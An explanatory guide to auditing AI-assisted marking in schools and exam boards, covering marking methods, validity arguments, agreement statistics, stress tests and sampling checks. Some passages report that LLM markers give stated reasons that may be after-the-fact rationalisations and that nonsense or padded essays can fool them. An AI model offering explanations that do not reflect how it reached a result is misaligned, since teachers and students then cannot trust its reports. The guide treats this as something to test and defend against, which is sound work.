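# How educators can audit and control AI-assisted marking

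## How AI marks student work, and what auditing and control mean

Marking means judging student work and giving it a score or grade; American sources call it grading or scoring. In AI-assisted marking, an AI system proposes or awards the mark, or drafts the feedback, whether or not a person reviews the result. Schools, universities and exam bodies use these systems to mark anything from one-word science answers to long essays. Some are simple sets of scoring rules, and others are large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produce text in response to instructions. A mark can decide whether a student passes a course or gets a university place, so educators need a way to check whether the AI's marks are sound, and someone has to be able to change the ones that are not.

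### One essay, from submission to grade

Before a fifteen-year-old writes an essay on why the First World War began, her teacher writes a mark scheme, which sets out what earns credit. For an essay, the scheme usually describes levels of quality, and the marker picks the level that fits best and then a mark within it. A teacher can ask a chatbot to draft those levels, and the draft then affects every mark that follows. A scheme that rewards "a range of causes" can rank the same essays differently from one that rewards "a judgement about which cause mattered most".

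If a student wrote an essay by hand, as most candidates in England's public exams still do, software has to turn a scan into text before a machine can mark it. LLM-based handwriting recognition can "correct" apparent errors or replace the word on the page with a common one, as Williamson points out in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper published in January 2026 by Ofqual, the exams regulator for England. A teacher who gives marks for spelling would then be marking the software's spelling instead of the student's.

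An AI system can then propose a mark, such as 14 out of 20, with a comment on each part of the mark scheme, and the teacher accepts the mark or changes it. Alternatively, the teacher can mark the essay herself and have the AI draft only the feedback. The AI can also check her marking by producing a second mark, and if the two marks differ widely, the essay goes to a colleague. Finally, the mark is added to the student's other marks and the total becomes a grade. Someone who sees only the grade can't tell which of these tasks the AI did.

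### Five routes to a machine mark

Williamson sorts marking systems by how they get from the student's text to the mark. The simplest systems apply fixed rules. For a science question whose answer is "oxygen", the program gives one mark to everyone who wrote the word and none to everyone else. Examiners decide beforehand which misspellings to accept and whether the chemical symbol counts. Because no judgement is made during marking, the method suits one-word answers but is useless for the war essay.

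A system built on hand-chosen features can mark essays. Developers choose measurable properties of a text, such as the complexity of its vocabulary (Williamson's example has 1,500 of them), and collect essays that humans have already marked. An algorithm works out which combination of features best predicts the human marks, and the resulting formula is used to mark new essays. Human judgement therefore affects the results through both the original marks and the choice of features. Essay length, for example, may help to predict human marks, but few teachers want to reward length itself. If developers include it, the system may agree more closely with human markers, but it becomes less clear what its marks mean.

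Developers can also let training determine the features instead of choosing them by hand. They train a deep neural network, a program with many layers of adjustable numbers, on marked scripts. Examiners influence it only through the marks they gave.

Developers can also fine-tune an LLM, which means taking a model that has already learned the patterns of language from a very large body of text and training it further on marked scripts. They have often done this with BERT, a language model from Google. The model again learns the examiners' judgement only from their marks. But it also keeps what it learned earlier, and the exam board usually cannot find out in full what text it learned from.

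The last route does not require marked scripts. Someone gives a general LLM the mark scheme, perhaps with a few marked examples, and asks for a mark, as a teacher does when pasting an essay into a chatbot. Human judgement enters through the mark scheme and the wording of the request. Williamson cautions that directing a model to apply a mark scheme does not make the scheme part of the model.

Williamson labels the routes A to E. The entries below are hers, except the fixed-rules entries on tracing and bias, which follow from the design.

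| Route | Can an expert trace the mark? | Does the same script always get the same mark? | Where bias can come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Fixed rules | Yes, by reading the rules | Yes | The rules |
| B. Hand-chosen features | Yes | Yes | The human marks in the training set |
| C. Neural network trained on marked scripts | No | Yes | The human marks in the training set |
| D. Fine-tuned LLM | No | Not necessarily, though it varies less than E | The human marks, and the text the LLM first learned from |
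| E. General LLM given a mark scheme | No | Not necessarily | The text the LLM first learned from |

A system is traceable if a suitably trained person can see how it got from the script to the mark. Not even the designers of a neural network can do that. A chatbot will give a reason for its mark on request, but the reason may have little to do with how it produced the mark. Williamson cites Naismith and colleagues, who warned that GPT-4's explanations of its ratings might be rationalisations of decisions that were based on biasing features of the text. An explanation still has some use, because a teacher can check it against the essay, but it isn't evidence of how the system works.

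Some philosophers think this demand for tracing is unfair. Zerilli and colleagues, whom Williamson discusses, argue that people are about as opaque as neural networks; an examiner can't give a complete and faithful account of how she arrived at 14 either. Maclure replies that this compares the machine with a person on her own, when institutions surround important decisions with procedures meant to catch individual failings. Maclure's example is the courts, and Williamson sees a parallel with exam boards, which train their markers together on the same mark scheme and monitor their marks statistically. The reply seems right for exam boards but weaker for a teacher marking alone, who may have no such procedures.

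LLM routes are inconsistent for two reasons. The models have built-in randomness, and Atil and colleagues, in work that Williamson cites, found that outputs varied even at the setting meant to suppress it. Companies also update their models, sometimes without announcing it, so a teacher who marks half her class in March and the other half in April may have used two different models without knowing. A system that always gives the same mark can still be wrong every time. For example, a rule that leaves out a valid synonym will reject it for every student, but because the error doesn't change, someone has time to find it.

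People choose a general LLM mostly because methods trained on marked scripts need marked answers to the same question or similar ones, which a classroom teacher rarely has. Exam boards in England have the same difficulty, because they write new questions for each session and hardly ever try them out on students first. Williamson cites research from 2024 and 2025 in which essay-scoring models trained for one particular task still tended to outperform general-purpose ones. Findings about accuracy date quickly, and many of the LLM marking studies she draws on tested GPT-4 or its close relatives. The opacity and variability are likely to last longer, because they come from how the systems are built. For now, a teacher who uses a general LLM, the easiest option, cannot trace how it reached a mark or rely on it to give the same mark again.

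### From Project Essay Grade to the classroom chatbot

Machine marking of essays is about sixty years old. Ellis Page argued in 1966 that computers could do it, and in 1968 he published results from Project Essay Grade, a program that worked from surface features of the text. It cost too much to run on the computers of the time, and Page put it aside for some two decades. Desktop computers revived the idea. The Intelligent Essay Assessor scored its first undergraduate essays in 1997, IntelliMetric began commercial scoring in 1998, and the American testing organisation ETS followed with e-rater in 1999. Programs like these, built or trained to mark one kind of task, are called scoring engines, and they are now well established in the Graduate Record Examination and in TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students. They have always had critics. In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation sponsored a contest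 to predict human scores on thousands of pieces of student writing. The investigators reported that machines were as reliable as people, but opponents replied that five of the eight sets consisted of paragraphs rather than essays. The next year, thousands of people signed a petition against machine scoring in high-stakes tests. Institutions had to buy or build an engine until 2022, when the release of ChatGPT made it possible for any teacher with a browser to get a mark for any essay.

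Few teachers seem to use AI for marking, at least in schools. Education Week's *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026) reports that 62% of US teachers use AI tools, compared with 61% a year earlier, based on a survey of 590 teachers between August and October 2026. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), which questioned 545 US teachers in April and May, also found that 62% had used AI for their work. Of those, 69% had used it to make study guides, quizzes or other classroom materials, and only 15% had used it for grading or written feedback. That is about 9% of all teachers, though the figure is rough because only 339 people answered the question.

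The British figure is similar. *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (Kenney, 2026) describes a June YouGov poll of 1,033 teachers for the education-technology trade show Bett. According to TechRadar's *Teachers are getting more comfortable using AI*, 8% in that poll use AI to mark. It is unclear whether this means 8% of all teachers or 8% of the roughly four in five who use AI at work, which would be about 6% of all teachers.

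Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* gives a much higher figure, based on Teacher Tapp, an app that polls teachers in England every day: 46% of teachers who used AI in late 2025 used it for marking. This is hard to believe, because the figure is out of order in a list that otherwise runs from highest to lowest, and Wespieser herself concludes that teachers use AI mostly for preparation and documentation, not marking. The figure could be a misprint, or it could include teachers who tried AI marking only once. Somewhat under one in ten schoolteachers, as of mid-2026, is the better estimate for both countries. None of these polls cover university staff or the marks that exam bodies produce with their own engines. Wespieser also finds that teachers rely mainly on general tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, even when specialist products exist. That finding is probably more reliable, so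 most teachers who mark with AI are probably using a general LLM.

### Marks that count and marks that help

How much this matters depends on how the mark is used. Summative marks count towards a result, such as a course grade or an exam certificate. Formative marks and comments are meant to help the student improve. The war essay could be marked for either purpose, and the AI's output might be word for word the same.

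A student can dispute or ignore a formative comment with little consequence. Williamson cites AcaWriter, a classroom writing tool whose feedback comes with a notice that the software doesn't understand writing the way people do and that it is fine to think it got something wrong. The measurement specialists Williamson surveys agree that the evidence for a machine's marks has to be stronger when more depends on the result, and stronger still when no human also marks the work. She expects AI marks to become more acceptable in formative and low-stakes work, while Ofqual's rules exclude AI as the sole marker in the qualifications it regulates.

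The two uses aren't always separate, however. A practice mark from November can end up in a predicted grade in March, when nobody remembers that a chatbot proposed it. Formative use also has a drawback unrelated to accuracy. Peetz Stephens (2026), in *How AI Could Help or Hurt Student Testing*, quotes Victor Lee, an education researcher at Stanford University, who says that a teacher giving feedback is also telling the student "I paid attention to what you said". That message is false if the teacher hasn't read the essay, even if the comment is good.

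### Audit, oversight, control and accountability

People who write about AI marking often confuse four ideas. An audit is a planned check of whether a marking process gives sound marks, with the evidence recorded. Human oversight means that a person reviews AI marks and has the power to change them. Control is the practical ability to decide how work is marked, notice wrong marks and change them. Accountability is the duty to explain a mark, answer for it and correct it if it is wrong.

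Educators can have either auditing or control without the other. Suppose a school tells its history teachers to mark the end-of-year essays with an AI product. One teacher gets back 120 marks, each with a comment, and has an evening to approve them. Checking them at two minutes an essay would take four hours, so she skims, changes two marks and approves the rest. In July a parent asks why his son got 11 instead of the expected 14.

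The teacher is accountable, since she approved the mark and the school expects her to defend it. Formally, she also had oversight, because she reviewed the marks and could have changed any of them. But she had very little control, because she didn't have time to read the essay closely enough to notice a wrong mark. If she ran the essay through the product again, it might give 12. She can read the product's comment to the parent, but the comment may not be the reason for the mark. Nobody audited the product, so neither she nor the school knows whether it tends to undermark essays like this one.

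Williamson draws on Tjong Tjin Tai's legal argument that a machine is still the decision-maker if a person approves its decisions without challenging them, for instance on an employer's instructions. Williamson concludes that phrases like "human oversight" mean little until someone specifies what the human is supposed to do. An instruction to "review all marks", for example, would have made no difference for this teacher.

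It is unknown how many real teachers are in her position, but many have to work out the arrangements alone. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Malek Ash and Senseman, reports a Gallup survey of 2,069 US public school teachers from February and March 2026. In the survey, 58% said they had no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback. Among those who had some guidance on grading, 54% said it neither encouraged nor discouraged the practice. Gallup's question was about what schools tell teachers, so those without guidance may still check every mark carefully, and their schools can still hold them answerable for their marks.

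More time, or an audit before the marks went home, would have given this teacher some control. For the audit, two colleagues could have marked thirty of the essays without seeing the product's marks, and the school could have compared the results and kept a record. The number of essays needed and the choice of comparison depend on what the school wants to be able to claim about the marks.

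## What an audit of AI marks must show

If the two colleagues mark their thirty essays and find that the product's marks are close to their own, the school knows that the product can roughly predict what its history teachers would have given. The father who asked about his son's 11 wants to know whether it is a fair measure of the boy's ability in history, which close agreement doesn't show. Both teachers and the product could give 11 and all be wrong, for instance because they all mark down plain prose.

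Assessment specialists call a mark valid to the degree that evidence supports reading it as a measure of what the teacher intended the task to measure. An audit has to produce that evidence. The largest part is usually agreement with human markers, but checking agreement doesn't reveal some serious errors.

### From an essay to a decision

Michael Kane, an American measurement theorist, treats validity as an argument. Anyone who acts on a mark relies on a chain of inferences from what the student wrote to a decision about her. Whoever is responsible for the assessment should state each inference and look for evidence for and against it. Williamson's Ofqual paper sets out a version with five inferences, which Shaw and Crisp designed for curriculum-based exams. The examples in the last column use the essay on the First World War.

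| Inference | What has to be true | How AI marking could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Construct representation | The task gets students to show the knowledge and skills it is about | Students who expect an AI marker write to please it |
| Scoring | The mark reflects the quality of the essay | The AI rewards length |
| Generalisation | The mark reflects how the student would do on similar tasks | The AI marks this question well and the next one badly |
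| Extrapolation | The mark indicates wider competence in history | The AI credits a list of causes and misses the judgement between them |
| Decision-making | The mark indicates likely success in further study | The AI pushes marks towards the middle, so a strong student misses a place |

Williamson argues that evaluators have to look beyond the obvious risk in scoring, because automated marking creates problems that human marking doesn't, or not in the same form. For example, students are likely to write differently once they know a machine will mark their work. If a department tests a product on last year's essays, which students wrote for a human reader, the product may therefore do better in the test than in use.

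### What agreement can support

In 2012, Williamson, Xi and Breyer, all of ETS, turned this way of thinking into guidelines in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. This Williamson is David, who did not write the Ofqual paper. The three ask for evidence on five matters: whether the engine's capabilities fit the purpose of the test, how well its marks agree with human marks, how its marks relate to independent measures of the same students, whether they generalise across tasks and versions of the test, and how using the engine affects people. The guidelines are for high-stakes tests in which an engine is used alongside human markers.

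David Williamson later distinguished four possible claims for machine marks, which the Ofqual paper summarises. The marks might predict what a human would have given. They might complement human marks, by judging some aspects of writing better and others worse. They might replicate human marking, including its faults, or they might improve on it. If a school's only evidence is agreement with human marks, it can make only the claim about prediction, because a method can produce the right marks without relying on anything a historian would recognise as relevant.

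A machine's marks can match human marks for the wrong reasons. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a comparison in which e-rater, the ETS engine, seemed less severe than human raters on language errors, gave too much credit for organisation and development, and occasionally undervalued content. Such errors can cancel out in an ordinary essay, so that the total looks right, but not in an essay with a brilliant argument and a messy structure. Once students learn that tidy structure raises their marks, they will supply more of it, and the old agreement figures will no longer apply.

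The human marks can also be at fault. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Modernizing Ground Truth*, point out that people can label data with perfect consistency and still share a bias. If researchers define engagement as raising a hand, they will agree about who is engaged and all overlook the quiet student who is following closely. Thomas and colleagues want researchers to use agreement statistics to find out where raters disagree and why, instead of treating a certain value as a pass. They write about labelling data for research, but a department can do the same with essays. If its two markers disagree mostly about essays that argue for a single cause, the mark scheme is probably unclear on that point, and an AI can't fix the mark scheme by matching one of the markers.

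### Three measures of agreement

Three statistics are common. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, for example, uses all three to judge the engine that helps mark the state's school tests. For the definitions, let $h_i$ be the human mark and $a_i$ the AI mark for script $i$, out of $n$ scripts.

Exact agreement is the share of scripts on which the two marks are identical:

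$$\text{exact agreement} = \frac{\text{number of scripts with } a_i = h_i}{n}$$

The exact agreement rate, which is the share of scripts given the same mark by both markers, is easy to understand but depends heavily on the scale. Two markers will often agree by chance on a three-point scale, while even two good markers will rarely give the same mark on a hundred-point scale. The rate also counts a one-mark difference the same as a thirty-mark difference.

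The standardised mean difference (SMD) measures whether the AI is harsh or generous overall. It is the gap between the two average marks, divided by the standard deviation of the human marks, $s_h$ (a measure of how widely they spread):

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar{a} - \bar{h}}{s_h}$$

To calculate the standardized mean difference (SMD), some evaluators divide the difference between the average marks by a standard deviation pooled from both sets of marks. An SMD of 0 means that the averages match, but there can still be large errors in both directions.

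Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) allows for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It compares the actual squared differences with the squared differences that would arise if someone shuffled the AI's marks and dealt them out to the scripts at random:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (h_i - a_i)^2}{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j (h_i - a_j)^2}$$

Identical marks give 1, and marks no better than the shuffled ones give 0. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, uses an approximation that makes it easier to see what goes into the number:

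$$\text{QWK} \approx r \times \frac{2\,\sigma_h\,\sigma_a}{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_a^2 + (\mu_h - \mu_a)^2}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of marks, $\mu_h$ and $\mu_a$ are their means, and $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_a$ are their standard deviations. The correlation is 1 whenever the AI's marks rise in a straight line with the human ones, whatever the slope. The fraction is 1 if the two sets have the same mean and standard deviation, and it shrinks as these differ more. In Uto's simulations the approximation differed from the true QWK by 0.005 on average.

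*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) traces the thresholds in common use to the 2012 framework. The QWK or the correlation between human and machine marks should be at least 0.70, and the SMD should be less than 0.15 in either direction. Degradation, which is the QWK between two human markers minus the QWK between a human and the machine, should be less than 0.10. The 0.70 threshold is a convention based on its square being about one half, which means that the model accounts for roughly half of the variation in marks and error accounts for the rest. According to ETS's later guidance on good practice, which Williamson quotes in the Ofqual paper, no single threshold suits every test, and evaluators have to justify one for their intended use.

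### An AI that meets the thresholds and misgrades thirty students

In a hypothetical department, 70 earns a first and anything below 50 is a fail. Human markers have marked 100 scripts. The AI puts the scripts in the same order but halves each mark's distance from 60.

| Scripts | Human mark | AI mark | Human result | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 50 | Fail | Pass |
| 20 | 50 | 55 | Pass | Pass |
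| 40 | 60 | 60 | Pass | Pass |
| 20 | 70 | 65 | First | Pass |
| 10 | 80 | 70 | First | First |

Both averages are 60, so the SMD is 0. The correlation is 1. For the QWK, twenty scripts are 10 marks out and forty are 5 marks out, which makes the average squared difference (20 × 100 + 40 × 25) ÷ 100 = 30. The human marks have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 120, and the AI's marks have a variance of 30. Since the means are equal, the average squared difference after shuffling is the sum of the two variances:

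$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{30}{120 + 30} = 0.80$$

The AI also passes the degradation test, unless two human markers in this department agree with each other at 0.90 or better. Only exact agreement looks poor, at 40%, and a department marking out of 100 would expect a low figure. Yet under the AI's marks, the number of firsts falls from 30 to 10, and all ten students who had failed now pass.

This fault is called central tendency bias. The AI gives marks too close to the middle, so it overmarks weak work and undermarks strong work. QWK is not very sensitive to it. If the AI shrank every distance from 60 by a fifth instead of a half, QWK would be 0.98, but the number of firsts would still fall from 30 to 10, because the twenty scripts at 70 would get 68. The example exaggerates the effect by putting twenty scripts exactly on the boundary, but real departments also have many students just above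 a boundary.

Evaluators also want the SMD because it exposes a different fault. Suppose the AI takes 10 marks off every script. The number of fails rises from 10 to 30, but the correlation is still 1 and QWK is 0.71, just above the threshold. The SMD is −0.91, a clear sign of the shift.

If the department knew about the problem, it could repair the halved marks by doubling each one's distance from 60. Casabianca and colleagues explain that developers can reset the average and spread of an engine's marks afterwards but cannot alter the correlation. In real data the correlation is below 1, so stretching the marks would also magnify the AI's random errors. The simplest way to notice the problem is to draw the two distributions side by side. The 2025 guidelines from the International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers, which Williamson summarises, recommend looking at distributions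 and at the size and nature of individual discrepancies, including extreme ones, as well as at correlations and average differences.

ETS researchers have proposed another statistic, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE). It measures how much better the AI's marks predict a script's true mark (the average that many human markers would give it) than giving every script the overall average would. A perfect predictor gets 1. Casabianca and colleagues found a test question where the engine had a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01, both well within acceptable limits, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. They offered no settled threshold for PRMSE, and estimating it requires some scripts with more than one human mark. But a department that sees statistics conflict like this should read the scripts before trusting any of them.

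### Why two human markers are the yardstick

Two experienced historians will often give the same essay different marks, so an AI that disagrees with one of them may differ no more than the other historian would. An auditor therefore needs to know how closely two people agree when they mark the same scripts separately. Without that figure, the auditor can't tell whether a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.65 between human and AI is poor or about as good as anyone could expect.

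It is an imperfect yardstick, and Uto shows that it can be too easy to beat. Evaluators often compare two humans with each other but compare the AI with the average of those two humans. An average contains less random error than a single mark, so the AI has a steadier target. Uto's model treats each human mark as a true mark plus random error. If $\rho_1$ is the reliability of one person's marks (the share of their variance that comes from true marks) and $\rho_2$ is the reliability of the average of two, then against that average

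$$\text{QWK of a perfect marker} \approx \sqrt{\rho_2}, \qquad \text{QWK of a marker as good as one human} \approx \sqrt{\rho_1\,\rho_2}$$

If two human markers agree at 0.70, $\rho_1$ is 0.70 and $\rho_2$ is about 0.82. An AI as good as one human marker would then reach 0.76 against their average (the human-like level), and a perfect marker would reach 0.91 (the ceiling). An AI that reaches 0.73 against the average is therefore worse than a human marker, even though its figure is higher than the 0.70 for human agreement. On essays from the 2012 Hewlett contest, Uto puts human agreement at 0.75 on average, the human-like level at 0.81 and the ceiling at 0.93. The gaps are wider on a set of essays by learners of English, where the averages are 0.50, 0.58 and 0.82. A department can avoid most of this problem by comparing the AI with each marker separately. The calculation also assumes that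 markers' errors are independent. If both markers share a bias, averaging doesn't remove it, and the real ceiling may be lower.

An AI can also do more harm than a human marker with the same agreement statistics. According to the ETS guidance, disagreement between two people mostly reflects their individual quirks, while disagreement between a person and an AI may also reflect a systematic difference between human and machine marking. If six tutors split the marking and one of them marks down short paragraphs, only that tutor's students are affected, and a colleague who compares the tutors' averages may notice. If the department's only AI has the same bias, every student who writes short paragraphs loses marks.

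High agreement between human markers on a question doesn't mean that an AI will mark it well. Hardy (2026), who analysed 890 results from studies of LLMs marking short answers, found that some of the tasks easiest for human scorers were the hardest for the models. Bennett and Zhang, quoted by Williamson, argued in 2015 that an engine can be validated only for a particular purpose, type of task and group of students. Schneider and colleagues recommend checking a model on each new exam, even if it was trained on a very large set of marked answers, but they admit that the human marking this requires removes much of the benefit. A vendor's report on English essays by American teenagers is therefore a reason to try a product on second-year chemistry in Leeds, but not a substitute for that trial.

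### The extra evidence that LLMs require

The 2012 framework dates from a time when engines predicted human marks from features that experts could inspect. A general LLM given a mark scheme does not predict human marks, nor does it work from features that experts can inspect. For this reason, Casabianca and other ETS researchers concluded in a 2024 paper, which Williamson discusses, that evaluators need more kinds of evidence for an LLM than for older engines. They want evaluators to record how they worded the instructions, which sample answers they included and why they chose the model. They also ask for studies of whether the model gives the same answer the same mark when run again, whether it stays consistent over time, and how any variation affects the reliability of students' results. They want experts to compare any reasoning the model writes out with the definition of what the test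 measures and, where possible, with their own annotations. To assess fairness, the researchers ask for a report on the model's original training data and its performance on established fairness measures.

A history department can do most of this. It can save its instructions and repeat its tests, but only the company knows the training data. The 2025 guidelines also call for AI scoring to be explainable, which is difficult when even the system's designers cannot trace how it produces a score.

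Ferrara and Qunbar, also in Williamson's survey, would relax that demand, arguing that insisting on full transparency would rule out AI scoring altogether. They would accept a system if experts can explain significant portions of its features and see that those are relevant, and if its marks are at least as accurate as human ones. That seems reasonable for an engine with a list of features, some of them obscure. It is much less clear how the first condition would apply to a chatbot, which has no such list, so an audit of a chatbot has to rely mostly on testing the marks it gives.

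### Tests a department can run

Before testing, two people should mark a set of scripts without seeing the AI's marks or each other's. The department should also record the product, the model version if it can find it, the date, the settings and the exact instructions, since the results apply only to that combination. It will need more scripts to detect smaller errors.

1. Mark the same scripts several times. Submit each script in a fresh session with nothing changed, and record the range of its marks and how often its grade changes. An average over all scripts can look stable while one student moves between 68 and 72. Turning down the temperature, the setting that controls an LLM's randomness, can even backfire: Tate and colleagues, whom Williamson cites, found that for some models and some groups of students it made the marks more variable, for reasons they could not identify. The department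 should look for missing marks as well, because an LLM occasionally returns a punctuation mark where the number should be.

2. Count the errors at grade boundaries. Make a table with the human grades down the side and the AI's grades across the top, and count the scripts that cross each boundary in each direction. A four-mark error that turns 62 into 66 changes no one's class, while a one-mark error that turns 70 into 69 does. Then make the same table for the two human markers. If they put 25 scripts in 100 in different classes, the AI's 30 in the worked example looks less alarming, but its errors all run towards the middle, and those of two people probably don't.

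3. Compare groups of students. Take the AI's mark minus the human mark for each script and average the differences within each group. An overall average of zero proves little: if the AI gives 80 native speakers one mark too many and 20 second-language writers four too few, the errors cancel exactly. Johnson and Zhang, in work that Williamson describes, also compare students whom human markers rate as equally good. This second comparison matters because central tendency bias raises the marks of any group with many weak scripts, which can look like favouritism or hide a real penalty. When they tested GPT-4o on essays they found differences between racial and ethnic groups, and could not determine which aspects of the writing caused them.

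4. Change the length or style of a script and leave its content alone. A colleague can pad an essay with repetition, rewrite it in grander language or add spelling mistakes, and submit both versions. Where the mark scheme gives no credit for the thing that changed, the mark should stay within the range found in the first test. It is also worth trying the reverse. Williamson notes that, without further evidence, nobody can tell whether an AI based its mark on only the first half of a response. Cutting a good second half and seeing whether the mark falls is a cheap way to get some.

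5. Submit nonsense. Useful examples include an essay with its words shuffled, one with a paragraph repeated several times, a fluent essay on the wrong topic, and a string of impressive sentences about alliances and mobilisation that make no argument. Any of these that gets a respectable mark shows that the AI's agreement on ordinary scripts rests partly on something other than their meaning.

6. Repeat the tests after every model update. For this the department needs a fixed set of scripts with agreed human marks, which it keeps out of the instructions it gives the AI. To catch unannounced updates, it should also rerun the set at the start of each marking period, and a change in the syllabus, the type of question or the student intake is a reason to test on new scripts.

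The nonsense test has a long history. ETS published a study called *Stumping e-rater* in 2001, which is listed in a bibliography on machine scoring from NCTE, the American association of English teachers. Les Perelman, a writing specialist at MIT and the best-known critic of the engines, built a program that produced meaningless essays, and some engines gave them high marks. Perelman (2024) also disputes the Hewlett investigators' claim that machines matched human raters, arguing in part that they never defined the writing ability the marks were supposed to measure. He was criticising older engines, but newer methods did not remove the weakness. Lottridge and colleagues, cited by Williamson, reported in 2023 that engines built on BERT were fooled more easily than a classical engine by shuffled words, off-topic essays and on-topic nonsense in complex language. A current chatbot may do better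 on all of these, and a department can test that in an afternoon.

### Why the AI's stated reason is weak evidence

These tests don't rely on the AI's explanation of a mark, which may be a rationalisation. When a teacher asks a chatbot why an essay got 11, it produces text that fits the essay and the number. If she told it the mark was 14, it would probably give a sensible case for 14.

Asking the model for its reasons before the mark helps a little, since the reasons can then influence the mark. But Williamson cites research by Turpin and colleagues showing that a model's written reasoning does not necessarily match the process behind its answer. Specialist tools, such as saliency methods, don't yet solve the problem. Saliency methods estimate how much each word in a script contributed to the mark, but Lottridge and colleagues judged in 2024 that they could not explain AI marks satisfactorily.

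Checking a comment against the essay can expose a fault but can't rule one out. If the chatbot's comment is that an essay ignores Austria-Hungary, and the essay has a page on it, the teacher has found an error. If the comment is accurate, the low mark may still be due to the essay's length. Adams, a philosopher Williamson discusses in connection with the demand for explanations, sees no obvious reason to prefer an explanation a system gives us to one we find for ourselves. In marking, there is a good reason to prefer the one we find, because a department can test it. If the reason given for the low mark is thin analysis, a colleague can strengthen the analysis in a copy of the essay, keep the length about the same and submit it several times. If the mark stays at 11, thin analysis was probably not the reason.

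## Ways of checking AI marks, and what each costs

A product can pass all of these tests in September and still give some wrong marks in June, so someone has to keep checking its marks while it is in use. Williamson sets out five ways to combine an AI marker with people. A person can check a sample of the AI's marks, review all of them, mark the same scripts in parallel, mark only the scripts that the system flags, or mark some criteria and leave the rest to the AI. The choice affects which errors a person could notice and whose time the work takes.

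### Checking a sample

To check a sample, an examiner picks scripts at random, marks them without looking at the AI's marks, and then compares the two sets of marks. She has to decide beforehand what counts as a serious error, such as a mark that puts the student in the wrong grade.

If the AI makes a serious error on a proportion $p$ of scripts, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen scripts contain no such error is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives

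$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

rounded up to a whole script. A reviewer who overlooks half of the errors in front of her is in the same position as a perfect reviewer facing half the error rate.

| Share of marks seriously wrong | Scripts to check | Scripts to check if the reviewer misses half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

The formula assumes a very large pile of scripts. In a class of 150 with 3 wrong marks, a teacher who checks $n$ scripts misses all three errors with probability

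$$\frac{(150-n)(149-n)(148-n)}{150 \times 149 \times 148}$$

This is just over 5% for 94 scripts and just under 5% for 95, so she must check 95. At five minutes a script, that takes her nearly eight hours, compared with twelve and a half to mark the whole class herself. An exam board with 100,000 scripts and the same error rate needs to check 149, which takes one examiner about twelve hours, or less than half a second per candidate. Sampling therefore takes far less time per candidate for an exam board than for a single teacher.

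Finding errors by checking a random sample takes more work as the AI gets better, because halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of scripts a teacher has to check to find one. If the AI marked 150 scripts and got only one wrong, the teacher would have to check 143 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

Finding one error doesn't mean finding them all. The teacher who checks 95 scripts will find, on average, about two of the three wrong marks, leaving about one uncorrected. Sampling helps estimate how often the AI goes wrong, but it corrects only the wrong marks that fall in the sample. If an exam board checks 149 scripts and finds no errors, an error rate of 2% or more is unlikely, but a rate slightly below 2% would still mean nearly 2,000 wrong marks among 100,000 candidates.

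Williamson asks what an exam board should do after it finds a wrong mark. If nobody can explain the error, the board may have to re-mark everything. If someone can explain it (say, the AI penalises essays with subheadings), the board could re-mark only the affected essays, but it would then have judged those students by slightly different criteria from everyone else. She also finds no consensus on how much evidence a board would need before relying on sample checks.

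Checking a small sample is a good way to find common faults, which current systems can still have. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (November 2026) compares the marks of seven recent models with those of teaching assistants on up to 56 student projects. The average gap ranged from 14 points out of 100 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 48 for GPT-6 Sol, mostly because the models gave lower marks. The set-up may explain part of the gap, since the models had a slightly modified rubric and no execution report. Even so, a teacher would need to check only five scripts, rather than 149, to notice a 48-point gap.

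Random samples are poor at exposing errors that affect only a small group. If ten of the 150 students write in a second language, a sample of 29 will contain about two of them. The teacher can add more of their scripts, and scripts close to a grade boundary, as long as she leaves these out when she estimates the overall error rate.

### Reviewing every mark

If a person reviews every mark, they have a chance to correct each wrong one. But Williamson cautions that this brings no gain in efficiency and that the reviewer may be uncritical or anchored. An anchored reviewer's judgement shifts towards a mark she has already seen. For example, a teacher who sees an 11 before she reads the essay may settle on 12 when she would otherwise have given 14. Full review should therefore catch absurd marks more reliably than plausible ones that are only a few marks out. Experiments have also found that teachers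 leave some visible errors uncorrected.

Williamson sees a benefit for research, because an exam board that reviews everything collects a great deal of data on how its AI marks. But if the reviewers saw the AI's marks first, the data will overstate their agreement with it. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), which reports a trial in a University of Michigan economics course, may show this effect. Teaching assistants used a tool called FeedbackWriter, which showed them GPT-4o's judgement on each criterion, and their final judgements matched the AI's 88.7% of the time. An expert who separately judged 60 of the essays agreed with the same kind of AI judgement 84.6% of the time. The gap is small and could have other causes, such as different standards, but it is consistent with the assistants being influenced by the AI's judgements.

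That expert's work is also a rare indication of how long careful checking takes. Judging each of the 60 essays on 35 criteria took the expert more than 13 hours, or over 13 minutes an essay. At that pace, the history teacher with 120 essays to approve in one evening would have needed more than 26 hours.

Instructors who review AI marks carefully redo much of the marking. *CoGrader* (2025) describes a study of 12 instructors, nine of whom said they compared most of the facts the AI cited with the students' reports. On one type of criterion, the instructors changed or overrode 64% of the AI's scores and comments, and they added about five comments of their own to each report.

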